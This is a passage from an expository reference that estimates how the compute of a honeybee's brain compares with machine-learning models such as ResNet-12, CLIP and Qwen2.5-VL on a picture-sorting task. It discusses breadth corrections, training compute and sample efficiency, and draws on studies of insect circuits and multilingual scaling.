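The breadth correction, $K$, is the factor by which to divide a whole-brain ratio so that both sides are equally narrow. It equals the compute of the whole brain divided by the compute of a brain built only for the task. If a shared stage uses $G$ units and each of $n$ tasks has its own stage of $m$ units, then

$$K = \frac{G + nm}{gG + m}$$

where $g$ is the fraction of the shared stage that a one-task brain would still need.

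If the tasks share nothing, $G$ is zero and $K$ equals $n$, the number of tasks. A brain with 50 separate modules of equal size would have a correction of 50, which is also Shah's rough guess for the bee.

If instead all the tasks run on the same circuits, $m$ is zero and $K$ equals $1/g$, regardless of the number of tasks. When each task needs all of the circuits, $g$ is 1 and no correction is needed, because a bee that only sorted pictures would need the same brain. When one task could run on a tenth of the circuits, $K$ is 10, even if the animal has only two tasks. The three-task brain in the example has a $K$ of 4.75, more than its number of tasks, because a one-task brain would need only 15 of the 80 shared units. If it needed all 80, $K$ would be 1.1.

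The honeybee's whole brain uses about 460 times as much compute as the four-layer network does to process all five pictures. If the brain consisted of 50 equal, separate modules and sorting pictures used only one, the ratio would fall to about 9. With circuits fully shared between tasks, the ratio would stay at 460 if sorting needed all of them, or fall to 46 if it needed a tenth. The earlier ratio of 150 counts only the mushroom bodies, about a third of the brain, so dividing it by 50 would exclude the other regions twice. The mushroom bodies would contain about 17 of the 50 modules, and dividing 150 by 17 also gives about 9.

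The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* is between these extremes. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used the Shapley value to divide the credit for a worm's performance among eight pairs of sensory neurons. Their data came from earlier experiments in which biologists destroyed some of the pairs with a laser and counted how often the worms then reached the source of an attractive chemical. The biologists had tested 31 of the 256 possible combinations, and Kaufman and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the results for the rest.

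One pair of neurons, called ASE, mattered most for all four chemicals analysed. The importance of the other pairs varied with the chemical, and credit was spread more evenly for serotonin than for the others. So the worm has a shared core and some specialisation around it. But all four tasks involve moving towards a chemical, so they probably share more than flying and sorting pictures do. A neuron's credit for performance also doesn't measure the compute it uses.

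Destroying the pairs in combination matters because other parts of a system can often take over the function of a missing one. When they do, removing one part at a time changes little, so an experimenter who measured a task's added compute this way would underestimate it.

The ASH pair of neurons had negative credit, because the worms reached the attractive chemicals more often, on average, without it. Other experiments show that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals. A worm built only to find food would score better without ASH. Breadth can therefore lower an animal's score as well as raise its compute, so matching the broad animal's score is easier for a program than matching the narrow animal's would be.

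### Storage and operations per second

Extra abilities don't always take extra operations. A phone can hold hundreds of programs, and the ones that aren't running take up storage but use no FLOP/s. If a machine has $n$ specialist programs that use $M$ FLOP each, and a small selector that uses $D$ FLOP to choose between them, then

$$\text{one at a time: } M + D \qquad \text{all at once: } nM$$

Both machines need to store all $n$ programs. Only the second one's running compute grows in proportion to its breadth.

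Take 50 programs the size of the four-layer network that matched the bees. Together they have about 5.6 million weights to store. If only one of them has to run during a choice, the machine uses about 1.4e8 FLOP for the five pictures, as before, and the whole-brain ratio stays near 460 as long as the selector is small. If all 50 have to run, the machine uses 7e9 FLOP and the ratio is about 9. (This assumes that the other tasks are as cheap to program as sorting small pictures, which is doubtful for flight.)

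The comparison therefore depends on which abilities the bee uses at the same time. In the maze she has to stay in the air, steer through the holes and compare pictures all at once, and a machine that did the same would need operations for all three. She doesn't dance or build honeycomb there, so a machine could keep programs for those tasks in storage until it needed them.

Carlsmith's formula is less favorable to the brain because it counts firing decisions even while a neuron is silent, and those decisions make up most of the bee's compute. A group of neurons needed only for dancing would still add more than three quarters of its usual compute to the total if it stayed silent throughout a visit to the maze. A fair comparison would either leave idle circuits out of the bee's total or keep the machine's idle programs running.

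Some breadth requires no extra operations from the brain either. A bee that learns another flower changes the strength of her existing synapses, and the estimate of her compute stays the same. Eventually she might run out of room and need more neurons. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* lists larger storage as one possible benefit of a bigger brain, along with more precise senses, more detailed perception and more parallel processing. Under Carlsmith's formula, extra neurons raise the brain's FLOP/s whichever of these benefits they provide, whereas a machine could add storage without adding FLOP/s.

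### Measuring breadth

If each task had its own module, the correction would require counting tasks. Biologists have a similar tool, the ethogram, which catalogues a species' natural behaviours. Chittka and Rossi write in *Social cognition in insects* that ethograms show social insects to have repertoires comparable to those of many mammals, or even larger. A large mammal's brain is about a million times bigger than an insect's, but according to *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees*, mammals' repertoires are not much bigger.

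This is hard to reconcile with a fixed amount of compute per behaviour. If each behaviour needed a module of the same size, the mammal would have about a million times as many behaviours. Either behaviours that the catalogues count equally take vastly different amounts of compute, or most of a large brain is used for something other than extra behaviours. In either case, dividing an animal's brain compute by its number of behaviours would not give the compute needed for a task.

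Body size may explain much of an animal's compute. Changizi (2010), in *Neuroscientist's Embarrassment*, counted behaviours in mid-twentieth-century ethograms and found that the number in a mammal's repertoire correlated with the size of its brain relative to its body, but not with absolute brain size. He argues that engineers who want the behavioural complexity of a cat may not need a cat-sized brain, because they aren't building a cat-sized body. If so, part of an animal's compute comes from having a large body, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to the range of things the animal can do. But Changizi admits that neuroscientists don't know why brain size increases so much with body size.

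Counts of behaviour are also unreliable as data. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* found no evidence that octopuses, squid and their relatives with bigger brains have more ways of foraging or defending themselves, but much of the data was missing and the number of recorded behaviours was uneven across species. Even for a worm, the count depends on how long someone watches. *Changes in Postural Syntax Characterize Sensory Modulation and Natural Variation* breaks the crawling of *C. elegans* into sequences of set postures. The researchers' curves suggested that more recordings would keep revealing new sequences, even among movements lasting about a second. A few sequences accounted for much of the movement, and a great many were rare.

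Another approach is to ask people how demanding an animal's behaviour seems. In AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), 83 people read descriptions of how four animals behave in the wild. Where possible, the descriptions hid whether the animal was a bird or a primate. The owl monkey and the grey parrot have about 1.5 billion neurons each, while the squirrel monkey and the blue and yellow macaw have about twice as many. Participants rated the behaviour in several areas of life and ranked those areas by their relevance to intelligence. The rankings determined how much each area counted towards the total.

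Respondents to the AI Impacts survey judged the two larger-brained animals more intelligent overall, and neither birds nor primates came out ahead. But the result came mainly from tool use, which appeared only in the descriptions of the larger-brained animals. Bumblebees would do surprisingly well by that standard, since Chittka and Rossi report that they can learn simple tool use by watching other bees, although in experiments and not in the wild. AI Impacts had no test scores for these species to compare with the ratings. The survey also measured how clever the behaviour seemed, so an animal could score well by doing one impressive thing.

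A narrower but firmer method is to measure variety within a single task. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior* compares marmosets, macaques and humans with a profile of 400 numbers instead of one average score. The same approach could test Shah's suspicion that bees can classify kinds of pictures that the program cannot. This would require many bees, because the profiles took hundreds of thousands of trials, and the bees in the main matching test made 1,132 visits to the maze. A classification profile would also not measure flight or navigation.

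It helps to distinguish breadth from skill. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines generality by how an agent's success depends on the difficulty of its tasks. Suppose that, on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, one agent succeeds at every easy task and no hard ones, while another succeeds at half of each. Their average scores are the same, but the first agent is more general because it can do everything up to a certain difficulty. A bee could be more general than a program in this sense and still be worse at classifying pictures.

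*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews two ways of grading the generality of AI systems. One, by Morris and colleagues, divides systems into narrow and general. The other, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, has five levels based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are. Because the top level requires the full range of human cognitive tasks, this scale suits a language model better than a bee, much of whose breadth lies in flying and building. It also only ranks systems, so we could know that one system is two levels above another and still not know whether to allow it twice the compute or a thousand times as much.

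## What breadth has been found to cost in artificial networks and nervous systems

Engineers can measure the breadth correction in artificial networks by training a network on more and more tasks and seeing how much larger it has to be to do each one as well as before. Nobody can give a bee an extra task and count the neurons it takes. Biologists have instead started with single tasks, building very small circuits that each do one thing an animal does.

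### Adding languages to a language model

Languages suit this kind of test because a model can learn any number of them and the same measure works for each. A model of fixed size tends to get worse at each language as it learns more of them, which engineers call the curse of multilinguality. *ATLAS* (2025) measures this decline using loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The researchers varied the number of languages, model size and the amount of training text, and compared the results with models trained on only one language.

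In the equation they fitted, a model's limited size adds an amount to the loss that grows with the number of languages. It can be written as proportional to

$$\frac{n^{0.11}}{P^{\alpha}}$$

where $n$ is the number of languages, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $\alpha$ describes how fast the loss falls as models grow. The power of 0.11 is small, so the curse is mild. Another part of the equation covers training text, and there the power is slightly negative, at −0.04. Each language needs a little less text of its own when the model is also learning others, presumably because languages have a lot in common.

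To keep the loss from rising as a model goes from one language to $n$, an engineer has to multiply its parameters by $n^{0.11/\alpha}$. An ordinary language model's running compute grows in proportion to its parameters, so this factor is also the breadth correction. The following figures are this reference's own calculations. If $\alpha$ is 0.34, the value from the study that produced the Chinchilla model, two languages need a model 1.25 times as large as one language does, and fifty need one 3.5 times as large. For fifty languages, the factor is 5.6 if $\alpha$ is 0.25 and 2.4 if it is 0.5.

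Rohin Shah guessed a factor of 50 for the bee, which is what fifty separate modules of equal size would give. The factor for fifty languages is less than a tenth of that. If a bee's tasks overlapped as much as languages do, the whole-brain ratio of 460 between the bee and the four-layer network would fall only to about 130, rather than to 9 as it does with Shah's factor. But a bee's tasks probably overlap less. French and Spanish share much of their grammar and vocabulary and describe nearly the same world, while hovering and sorting flowers share some early vision and perhaps not much else.

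Adding languages might in principle take even fewer resources. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) sets out conditions for a space of embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a model represents pieces of text, to serve every language perfectly. It proves that the capacity of such a space has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so a hundred languages need about twice the capacity of ten. This is believable if one thinks of labels, since six binary digits are enough to label 64 languages. The proof covers only the capacity needed to store the representations, though, and a model also has to compute them. In the paper's tests of real embeddings, quality fell as languages were added, by an amount that depended on the data, the compute and the evaluation method.

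Breadth sometimes does not reduce performance, and can even improve it. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) studies post-training, the stage in which engineers teach a finished language model particular skills. Models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families were trained to solve mathematical problems and to call other software, using examples in more and more languages. Accuracy generally improved or held steady, and the languages with the least text available gained most. The only clear decline was in the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whose accuracy at calling software rose until training covered four or five languages and then fell slightly. Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters showed no such decline on the same task, so breadth seems more likely to reduce performance when a network has little spare capacity. However, the models had already seen many languages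 before post-training, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how learning a language from scratch would affect performance.

### One network for two hundred brain cells

Languages are large, loosely defined tasks. Predicting how a single brain cell will respond to a picture is a much smaller one. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 60 million parameters to predict the responses of neurons in macaque V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex whose neurons respond to particular edges, curves, colours and textures. They then compressed it into small networks, one for each neuron, each with 5,000 times fewer parameters and comparable accuracy.

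*Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, the study's preprint by Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023), describes the method in more detail. The researchers recorded from three monkeys in 44 sessions, each with about 50 neurons and 2,000 pictures, and kept four sessions for testing. After a correction for noise, the large network explained about 60 per cent of the variation in a typical neuron's responses, compared with 45 per cent for features taken from ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

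The researchers first used distillation, training a small network with five layers of 100 filters to copy the large network's predicted responses to 12 million pictures. They then pruned the small network by removing the filters that contributed least and retraining what was left, stopping when performance had dropped by 5 per cent. A typical compact network had 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the large one, and still explained 55 per cent of the variation.

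The factor of 5,000 reflects waste in the large network as well as its breadth, since it served every neuron while each compact network serves only one. Cowley and colleagues separated the two effects by building one compact network for all the test neurons, of which there were about 200, at 50 per session. The neurons shared the first three layers, and each had its own later stages. With only ten filters in each shared layer, this network already did better than the ResNet50 features, and its accuracy levelled off at around 50 filters per layer. Shared layers with random filters did worse, so the choice of filters mattered as well as their number.

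Fifty filters per layer is about what one compact network has for itself. A network that the researchers studied closely, for a neuron that responds to small dots, had 54 in its third layer. The shared stage for 200 neurons is therefore about as large as the stage for one, and only the later stages multiply. Suppose that 150 of a typical network's 164 filters are in the three early layers and 14 are in the later ones. The breadth correction, counted in filters, is then

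$$K = \frac{150 + 200 \times 14}{164} \approx 18$$

for 200 outputs. The split between early and late is this reference's guess. With 120 early filters and 44 late ones, the correction would be about 55. A count of operations would give a lower figure in both cases, because the shared layers work on a larger picture and do most of the arithmetic.

The balance between the shared and the separate stages can differ from one brain area to the next. *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex* (Du) describes networks fitted to V1 neurons in mice and monkeys. The networks started with four shared layers, but two were enough. The first could be as small as 16 filters, while the second had to be large because V1 neurons vary in so many ways. Most of the capacity needed to handle this variety therefore comes after a small set of general-purpose filters. Small models of this kind explained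 70 per cent of the variance in the neurons' responses.

Few parameters do not mean few operations, which matters for anyone tempted to turn these results into a compute ratio. The compact V4 networks halve the picture's width and height twice and end with a grid 28 positions square, which implies an input of about 112 by 112 pixels. A first layer of 50 filters, each with 75 weights, would then need

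$$2 \times 112 \times 112 \times 75 \times 50 \approx 9 \times 10^{7} \text{ FLOP}$$

for one picture, which is three times the compute of the entire four-layer network that matched the bees. Yet on the middle of Carlsmith's ranges, a single neuron with 3,000 synapses uses only about 2,000 FLOP in the tenth of a second over which the researchers counted spikes. The compact network uses so much more because it has to repeat the work of the retina, V1 and V2 before it reaches the one cell it is meant to imitate. In the monkey, thousands of other cells use the same early stages.

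Michigan Public's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026) reports Cowley's view that AI vision systems could probably be smaller and perform better. The result supports the claim about size. Mitya Chklovskii, a neuroscientist at the Flatiron Institute who was not involved, objected that shrinking alone won't make a system see as well as a person, who can recognise a friend with a suntan or a new haircut from almost any angle. A network that predicts a V4 neuron's responses does not recognise people, so showing that recognition takes little compute would require compressing a network that recognises faces under all those conditions and finding that it still worked.

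### Breadth in storage

Engineers can also add parameters without adding operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers have a large number of alternative versions, called experts. A small part of the network, the router, selects a few experts to run for each token. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, for instance, stores about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, so it takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary model a tenth of its size.

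The saving is less than tenfold if the models must perform equally well, since a mixture usually performs worse than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. The router also learns its own way of dividing work among the experts, often based on features of the text that have little to do with tasks as people would list them, so the experts are not one-task modules. Still, these models gain breadth mainly by using more storage.

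### The bee's task on broader machines

Another way to account for breadth is to give the bee's task to a broader machine instead of adjusting the bee's side of the comparison. guicost calls two such machines, CLIP and Image GPT, very interesting comparisons but outside the scope of the post. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and Image GPT generates pictures the way a language model generates text. The calculation below is original to this reference.

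CLIP can do the bee's task without further training. It turns the sample and the four candidates into lists of numbers, and picks the candidate whose list is most like the sample's. The smallest version that uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 49 patches. It adds one more position for a summary and applies about 85 million weights at each of the 50 positions. That makes

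$$2 \times 85 \times 10^{6} \times 50 = 8.5 \times 10^{9} \text{ FLOP}$$

and the remaining steps raise the total to about 8.8e9. A larger version has 302 million weights and 257 positions, and needs about 1.6e11.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the open model from the rodent tests, is a general vision-language model that uses 1.2e12 FLOP per picture at CLIP's picture size. Its image network, which has about 630 million weights, processes the picture as 256 small patches, using 3.2e11 FLOP. The model then merges the patches into 64 tokens and passes them to a language model of 7 billion parameters, which uses another 9.0e11 FLOP. Instructions and an answer totaling 50 tokens would add 7e11 FLOP for each choice.

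The figures for the bee are the same as before: 2.2e10 FLOP for five seconds of the mushroom bodies and 6.5e10 FLOP for five seconds of the whole brain. Each machine processes all five pictures.

| Machine | FLOP per picture | Compute ratio, mushroom bodies | Compute ratio, whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 2.8e7 | 150 | 460 |
| ResNet-12 | 1.05e9 | 4 | 12 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 8.8e9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
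| CLIP, larger version | 1.6e11 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.2e12 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

The machine's advantage disappears with the smaller version of CLIP, which uses about as much compute as the bee. Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses a hundred times as much compute as the bee, even when the bee's whole brain is counted. The last column is the fairer comparison for these machines because it counts all the compute on both sides.

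The result for CLIP is not very firm, because Carlsmith's ranges alone would let the whole-brain ratio of 1.5 be anything from 0.02 to 125. The result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is firmer, because the ratio would still be about 0.8 with all three of his values at their highest. Even if the pictures were shrunk to one token each and the answer were one token long, the language model alone would use 8.4e10 FLOP, more than the whole bee brain's 6.5e10 at the middle values. A mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters per token instead of 7 billion, and the same image network, would reduce the compute per picture from 1.2e12 to about 7e11 FLOP.

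The general models are also better at the task than the bees, so the two are no longer matched in performance. OpenAI reported that the smaller version of CLIP labels about 65 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-100 correctly when choosing among a hundred categories with no examples to learn from. CIFAR-FS uses the same pictures, but each choice is among only five categories, which is far easier. A weaker general model that only matched the bees would need less compute, so the ratio would rise.

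Some of CLIP's extra compute comes from its larger input rather than its breadth. Its input has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR picture, though it does only about a sixth as much arithmetic per pixel as ResNet-12. Software has to enlarge a 32 by 32 picture before CLIP can process it, so most of the compute goes to pixels that add no information. A commenter on guicost's post mentioned two other ways to make networks more efficient. Storing weights as 8-bit integers makes each operation less demanding but doesn't change the number of operations, so it wouldn't alter these ratios. Skipping weights close to zero would alter them on hardware that can take advantage of it.

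The choice of machine can change the ratio in the table by a factor of more than 40,000, even with the same bee in the same maze. These machines are broad in different ways from a bee. Qwen2.5-VL-7B can describe a photograph and write a computer program, but it can't fly. Counting all of its compute toward a choice between four pictures is just as unfair as counting the bee's whole brain. The table therefore doesn't show that a machine with the bee's range of abilities would need at least as much compute as CLIP.

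### Circuits that do one thing

Biologists have found that some tasks that look demanding take very few neurons. For example, bees can learn to choose a picture with two items over one with four. Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy*, reproduced this behavior with a model of four neurons.

The model depends on how a bee looks at a pattern. She flies over the items one by one at a distance of one or two centimetres, so she sees only a small patch at a time. One neuron responds each time the patch turns from light to dark or back. It excites two others, which hold their activity for a while by feeding back to themselves. One receives a strong signal and is almost fully active after any recent change. The other receives a weak signal and builds up slowly, so its activity reflects how many changes there have been. The fourth neuron subtracts the second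 one's activity from the first one's, so its own activity drops as the items go by. The bee leaves if it drops below a threshold before she finishes the scan, and otherwise she lands.

With these rules, the model predicted the landings and departures of a real bee from her recorded flight path. It also reproduced the results of another experiment, in which bees had learned to pick the smaller number and treated a blank sheet as less than one. The model did better there than the bees, which failed to choose zero over two.

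An older model needed far more neurons because it took in all the items at once. *Counting insects* describes it as having 530 units and estimating up to five items, and adds that 500 extra neurons would hardly be noticeable even in a fruit fly's brain. The bee can do without most of those neurons because it moves, but movement takes time, and a compute ratio counts all the compute used during that time. At the middle of Carlsmith's ranges, four neurons use about 2e5 FLOP for their firing decisions in five seconds, while the whole bee brain uses 6.5e10, or 325,000 times as much. An experimenter who timed the bee and counted her whole brain's compute would conclude that bees need a lot of compute to count, when the circuit that does the counting may use very little.

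The figure of four neurons also leaves out much of what counting requires. The first neuron sums the output of many cells in the bee's optic lobe, which the model takes as given. Other parts of the brain have to steer the flight, remember which items the bee has already passed, and reset the circuit when she moves on. Vasas and Chittka expect real counting to take more than four neurons, perhaps tens, because biological neurons are noisy. They also chose the connection strengths by hand, as *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* points out. That paper proposes a single neuron that learns to count, which is smaller but has to include a means of learning.

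Their model could also be wrong. It processes each picture separately, so it can pick out the largest or smallest number but not the middle one of three. If bees can learn to pick the middle number, they must have more than this circuit.

A model of bee vision performs a wider range of tasks. It is the model from *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) in which 36 lobula neurons were enough to recognise patterns. In the full version, 5,625 light receptors feed 625 neurons in the first stage of the optic lobe, which feed 250 in the next, which feed 50 in the lobula. A simplified mushroom body then learns which patterns bring a reward. The model shapes its early connections without rewards, by scanning pictures of flowers and landscapes.

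MaBouDi and colleagues' model of bee vision learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, spirals from their mirror images, and one human face from another. With its lobula reduced to 36 neurons, it still did better than chance on all three tasks, but with 16 it could no longer tell faces apart. The team tried only four sizes of one design, so the smallest version that can distinguish faces has somewhere between 17 and 36 lobula neurons, and another design might need fewer. Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, therefore went a little too far when he said in the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* that the team had determined the minimum number of neurons for such tasks.

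If the 36-neuron version keeps five neurons in the second stage for each one in the lobula, it has 841 neurons between the light receptors and the mushroom body. This is 0.2 per cent of the roughly 430,000 neurons in a bee's two optic lobes, but it can't be taken as the share a bee uses to recognise patterns, because the model has an easier job. It sees only in shades of green, with one eye, and the researchers decide where it looks, whereas a bee has to discover that for herself. When the model scanned only the lower half of the plus and multiplication signs, as real bees do, it was right at least 96 per cent of the time. When it scanned the whole pattern, it was right only about 60 per cent of the time, and it did no better standing still.

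The model also failed a test that real bees pass, in which the correct pattern has a particular arrangement of stripes in each of its four quarters. MaBouDi and colleagues suggest that the model would need longer scans and a working memory to combine the quarters, which would require more neurons or time. The size of such a model is therefore best read as a lower limit on what the bee uses, because the model would need every ability it lacks before it could do the bee's job.

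### A small circuit that learns something new

A model of a moth's smell circuit provides some evidence on whether one circuit can perform different tasks. Delahunt and Kutz (2018), in *Putting a bug in ML*, took a model of the part of a hawk moth's brain that learns odours and taught it to read handwritten digits. They fed it the brightness of 85 pixels in place of odours, enlarged the input stage from 60 units to 85, and attached ten output neurons, one for each digit. The model's mushroom body had 2,550 neurons, compared with about 4,000 in the moth.

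After one to ten examples of each digit, it read 70 to 80 per cent of new ones correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Standard machine-learning methods did worse with so few examples, and specialised few-shot programs did about equally well but needed training beforehand. An earlier model of a honeybee's mushroom body had read more than 80 per cent of the same kind of digits correctly after 200 to 2,000 examples of each. Delahunt and Kutz take this as a sign that mushroom bodies are not limited to smell.

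That partly supports the case in which all of an animal's tasks run on shared circuits and the breadth correction doesn't grow with their number. But the researchers switched the model from odours to digits and didn't have it do both at once, so nobody knows how much one skill would have interfered with the other. They also made vision very easy by shrinking each picture to 12 by 12 pixels and using the average picture of each digit to select the 85 most informative pixels. A bee's optic lobes have to find the useful features of a scene that moves as she flies.

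Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka, in *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness*, also favour shared circuits. They think the complexity of bees' behaviour probably comes from many streams of information meeting in central regions, above all the mushroom bodies, and not from an independent module for each ability. If so, no set of neurons is used only for pattern recognition, and we can't find that task's share of the brain by modelling the task separately, because the same neurons would also appear in the models for counting and odours.

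Their comparison with people who have damage to V1 suggests what some of the remaining compute may be used for. These people report seeing nothing in part of their field of view. When asked to guess, they can still locate objects there, tell movements apart and avoid obstacles, and Tamietto and colleagues note that some of this survives even the loss of the entire cortex on one side of the brain. But they tend to lose flexibility. The remaining abilities don't carry over well from one situation to another, and they don't combine with touch or hearing. So a small pathway can perform many visual tasks in a limited form, and a larger system seems to add the ability to do them under varied conditions. However, bees have only a million neurons and can still group patterns according to context and recognise by touch an object they have only seen.

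Even fifty circuits the size of the digit reader, with no neurons shared between them, would have only about 130,000 neurons, an eighth of the number in a bee's brain. The other seven eighths must do something else, which could include coping with noise, turning raw sight and smell into usable signals, controlling six legs and four wings, or performing tasks nobody has listed.

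## Learning, prior knowledge and the compute spent before the test

The bee ratios so far include only compute used after the bee enters the maze, but by then both the bee and the program have already learned most of what they need. A reader of Shor's bee study objected that most of a machine's compute goes into training, and expected that counting it would bring the machine much closer to the bee. Training ResNet-12, the network that scored 72.8 per cent, takes about 3.5 million times as much compute as processing one picture. The bee's brain works on a choice for about five seconds, after running for weeks.

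### A month of life and a training run

The estimates in this section are this reference's own, except where a source is named. Suppose that a worker bee lives for a month, or 2.6 million seconds. This is a round assumption, but doubling or halving it would matter little next to the other uncertainties. Her whole brain then uses

$$1.3 \times 10^{10} \times 2.6 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP}$$

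in a lifetime.

For the program, training compute is the number of pictures it processes during training, multiplied by the compute for one picture and then by three. One part of the three is for running the network forwards. The other two are for working backwards through it, to find how each layer's output and each weight contributed to the error. (The experts who suggested doubling the brain's figure to allow for learning had a slightly cheaper version of this in mind.)

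Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-12 on episodes, which are small practice tests. Each episode had five categories, with five labelled examples and six pictures to classify in each, or 55 pictures in all. The real test gives only one example per category, but the network did better when it practised with more. An epoch was 1,000 episodes, and the version that scored 72.8 per cent stopped after 21 epochs. It had processed about 1.2 million pictures by then, which gives

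$$3 \times 1.05 \times 10^{9} \times 21 \times 1{,}000 \times 55 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP}$$

The bee's lifetime therefore takes about nine times as much compute as the program's training. The bee uses 12 times as much compute to make one choice with her whole brain as the program uses to process all five pictures, so counting training hardly changes the machine's advantage.

But that result depends on how one reads the training schedule. The planned length was 60 epochs, and the stopping point of 21 seems to come from an earlier run on fewer categories. Training updated the network after each batch of eight episodes, so if an epoch was 1,000 batches rather than 1,000 episodes, all the totals are eight times higher.

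| Training schedule | Pictures processed | Training compute, FLOP | Compute ratio, bee's lifetime to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 epochs of 1,000 episodes | 1.2 million | 3.6e15 | 9 |
| 60 epochs of 1,000 episodes | 3.3 million | 1.0e16 | 3 |
| 21 epochs of 1,000 batches | 9.2 million | 2.9e16 | 1.2 |
| 60 epochs of 1,000 batches | 26 million | 8.3e16 | 0.4 |

The uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimates for the brain is enough by itself to put the ratio of 9 anywhere from 0.1 to 800. So the reader's objection may well be right for ResNet-12, but we can't tell. We can be more confident that the machine has an advantage in the case of the four-layer network, which only matches the bees' score. If it trained on as many pictures as ResNet-12, the ratio would be about 350 on the shortest schedule and 15 on the longest.

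Counting the bee's whole lifetime of compute is harsh, because she spent the month learning about flowers, landmarks and the way home, while the program trained only on sorting pictures. If only a fiftieth of her life counts, following Rohin Shah's guess about the breadth of a bee's tasks, the ratio of her compute to the program's falls from 9 to 0.2, so the program used more. Comparing the bee with a broader program also reverses the result. Training the smaller version of CLIP on one pass through its 400 million pictures takes about 1e19 FLOP, assuming that training on a picture takes three times the compute of running the model on it. That is about 300 times the bee's lifetime compute, even without the captions.

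Training has another property that a lifetime lacks, which is that engineers pay for it once. If $M$ is the compute for one answer, $T$ the training compute and $N$ the number of answers the program ever gives, then each answer costs

$$M + \frac{T}{N}$$

and for ResNet-12 the second term falls below the first after about 3.5 million pictures. Engineers can also copy the trained network as often as they like, whereas every new bee has to live her own life.

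A commenter on a LessWrong post by the user Jesse about the efficiency of brains extended this argument to the board game Go. It takes at least tens of thousands of children in full-time Go schools to produce one world champion, who stays on top for perhaps five or ten years, while one training run produces a program whose skill never declines. On this view, the compute counted for the human champion should include the lifetimes of everyone who failed. The bee comparison doesn't need such a multiplier, because 60 per cent is the average score of the bees tested, not the score of the best one.

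### Efficiency in compute and efficiency in examples

A system is efficient in compute if it learns a task with few operations, and efficient in examples if it learns from few pictures, trials or pieces of text. The two are related by

$$T = E \times p \times c$$

where $E$ is the number of different examples, $p$ is the number of times the learner goes over each one, and $c$ is the compute it spends each time. A learner can make do with few examples by going over them more often or by working harder on each, so it may be very efficient in examples and wasteful in compute.

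In the maze, the bees trained on only four pictures, one from each category. In about 80 rewarded visits, with five pictures in view on each, a bee would have had around 400 looks at them. ResNet-12 trained on 80 categories of 600 pictures, or 48,000 in all, and went over each about 24 times. That is 12,000 times as many pictures as the bees had and nearly 3,000 times as many looks. ResNet-12 was also trained on the task used in the test, whereas the bees had practised only finding an identical picture.

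Shor found the bees' learning more impressive than the program's for this reason, but added that the bees might have started with more relevant knowledge. Learning from a few examples is easy for a system that already has suitable features. Wibowo and colleagues freeze their network after its initial training, and it then learns a new category by averaging the features of a few examples. This step takes about 0.7 billion multiply-accumulates, roughly what the network needs to process five pictures, but that figure excludes the initial training that produced the features.

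Shor doubts that the bees already knew the categories, because they did no better with flowers, which they should know best, than with the other pictures. Familiarity can help a lot. By the end of training, the program was right nearly 100 per cent of the time on test tasks made from its training categories, against about 72 per cent on new ones. Familiarity could have helped the bees too without raising their flower scores above the rest, because the two kinds of flower in the maze looked very similar and poor eyesight may have limited every score. Evolution may also have given them something more general than knowledge of flowers, such as visual features that suit outdoor scenes or a tendency to treat similar things alike.

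The 80 visits are hard to interpret for a different reason. When other researchers trained bees to recognise photographs of faces, the bees needed about 30 exposures to the same pictures before they chose with reasonable accuracy. Shor guesses, without much confidence, that bees need the repetition to understand what the experimenter wants rather than to learn the pictures. The program doesn't have to work out the task, because the task is built into its design.

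Everything the bee saw before the maze could also count as examples. At ten images per second for half of each day, she would take in about 13 million in a month, eleven times as many as the program processed in its shortest training run. Time in a dark hive would reduce that number a lot, and none of the images came with a label. So whether a bee learns from fewer examples than a program depends on whether that month of looking around counts as training.

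### Newborn chicks and networks with the same experience

One way to remove this uncertainty is to control everything an animal sees from birth and give a machine the same views. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) did this with chicks in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* A vision transformer, such as the one in the smaller version of CLIP, is reputed to need enormous numbers of pictures, partly because it starts without the assumptions about space built into a convolutional network.

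The chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object a chick could see was a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees. Newborn chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see early in life and stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed this object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. The task is hard because turning one of these objects can change the image more than swapping it for the other. The chicks did well from the familiar viewpoint and from all 11 new ones.

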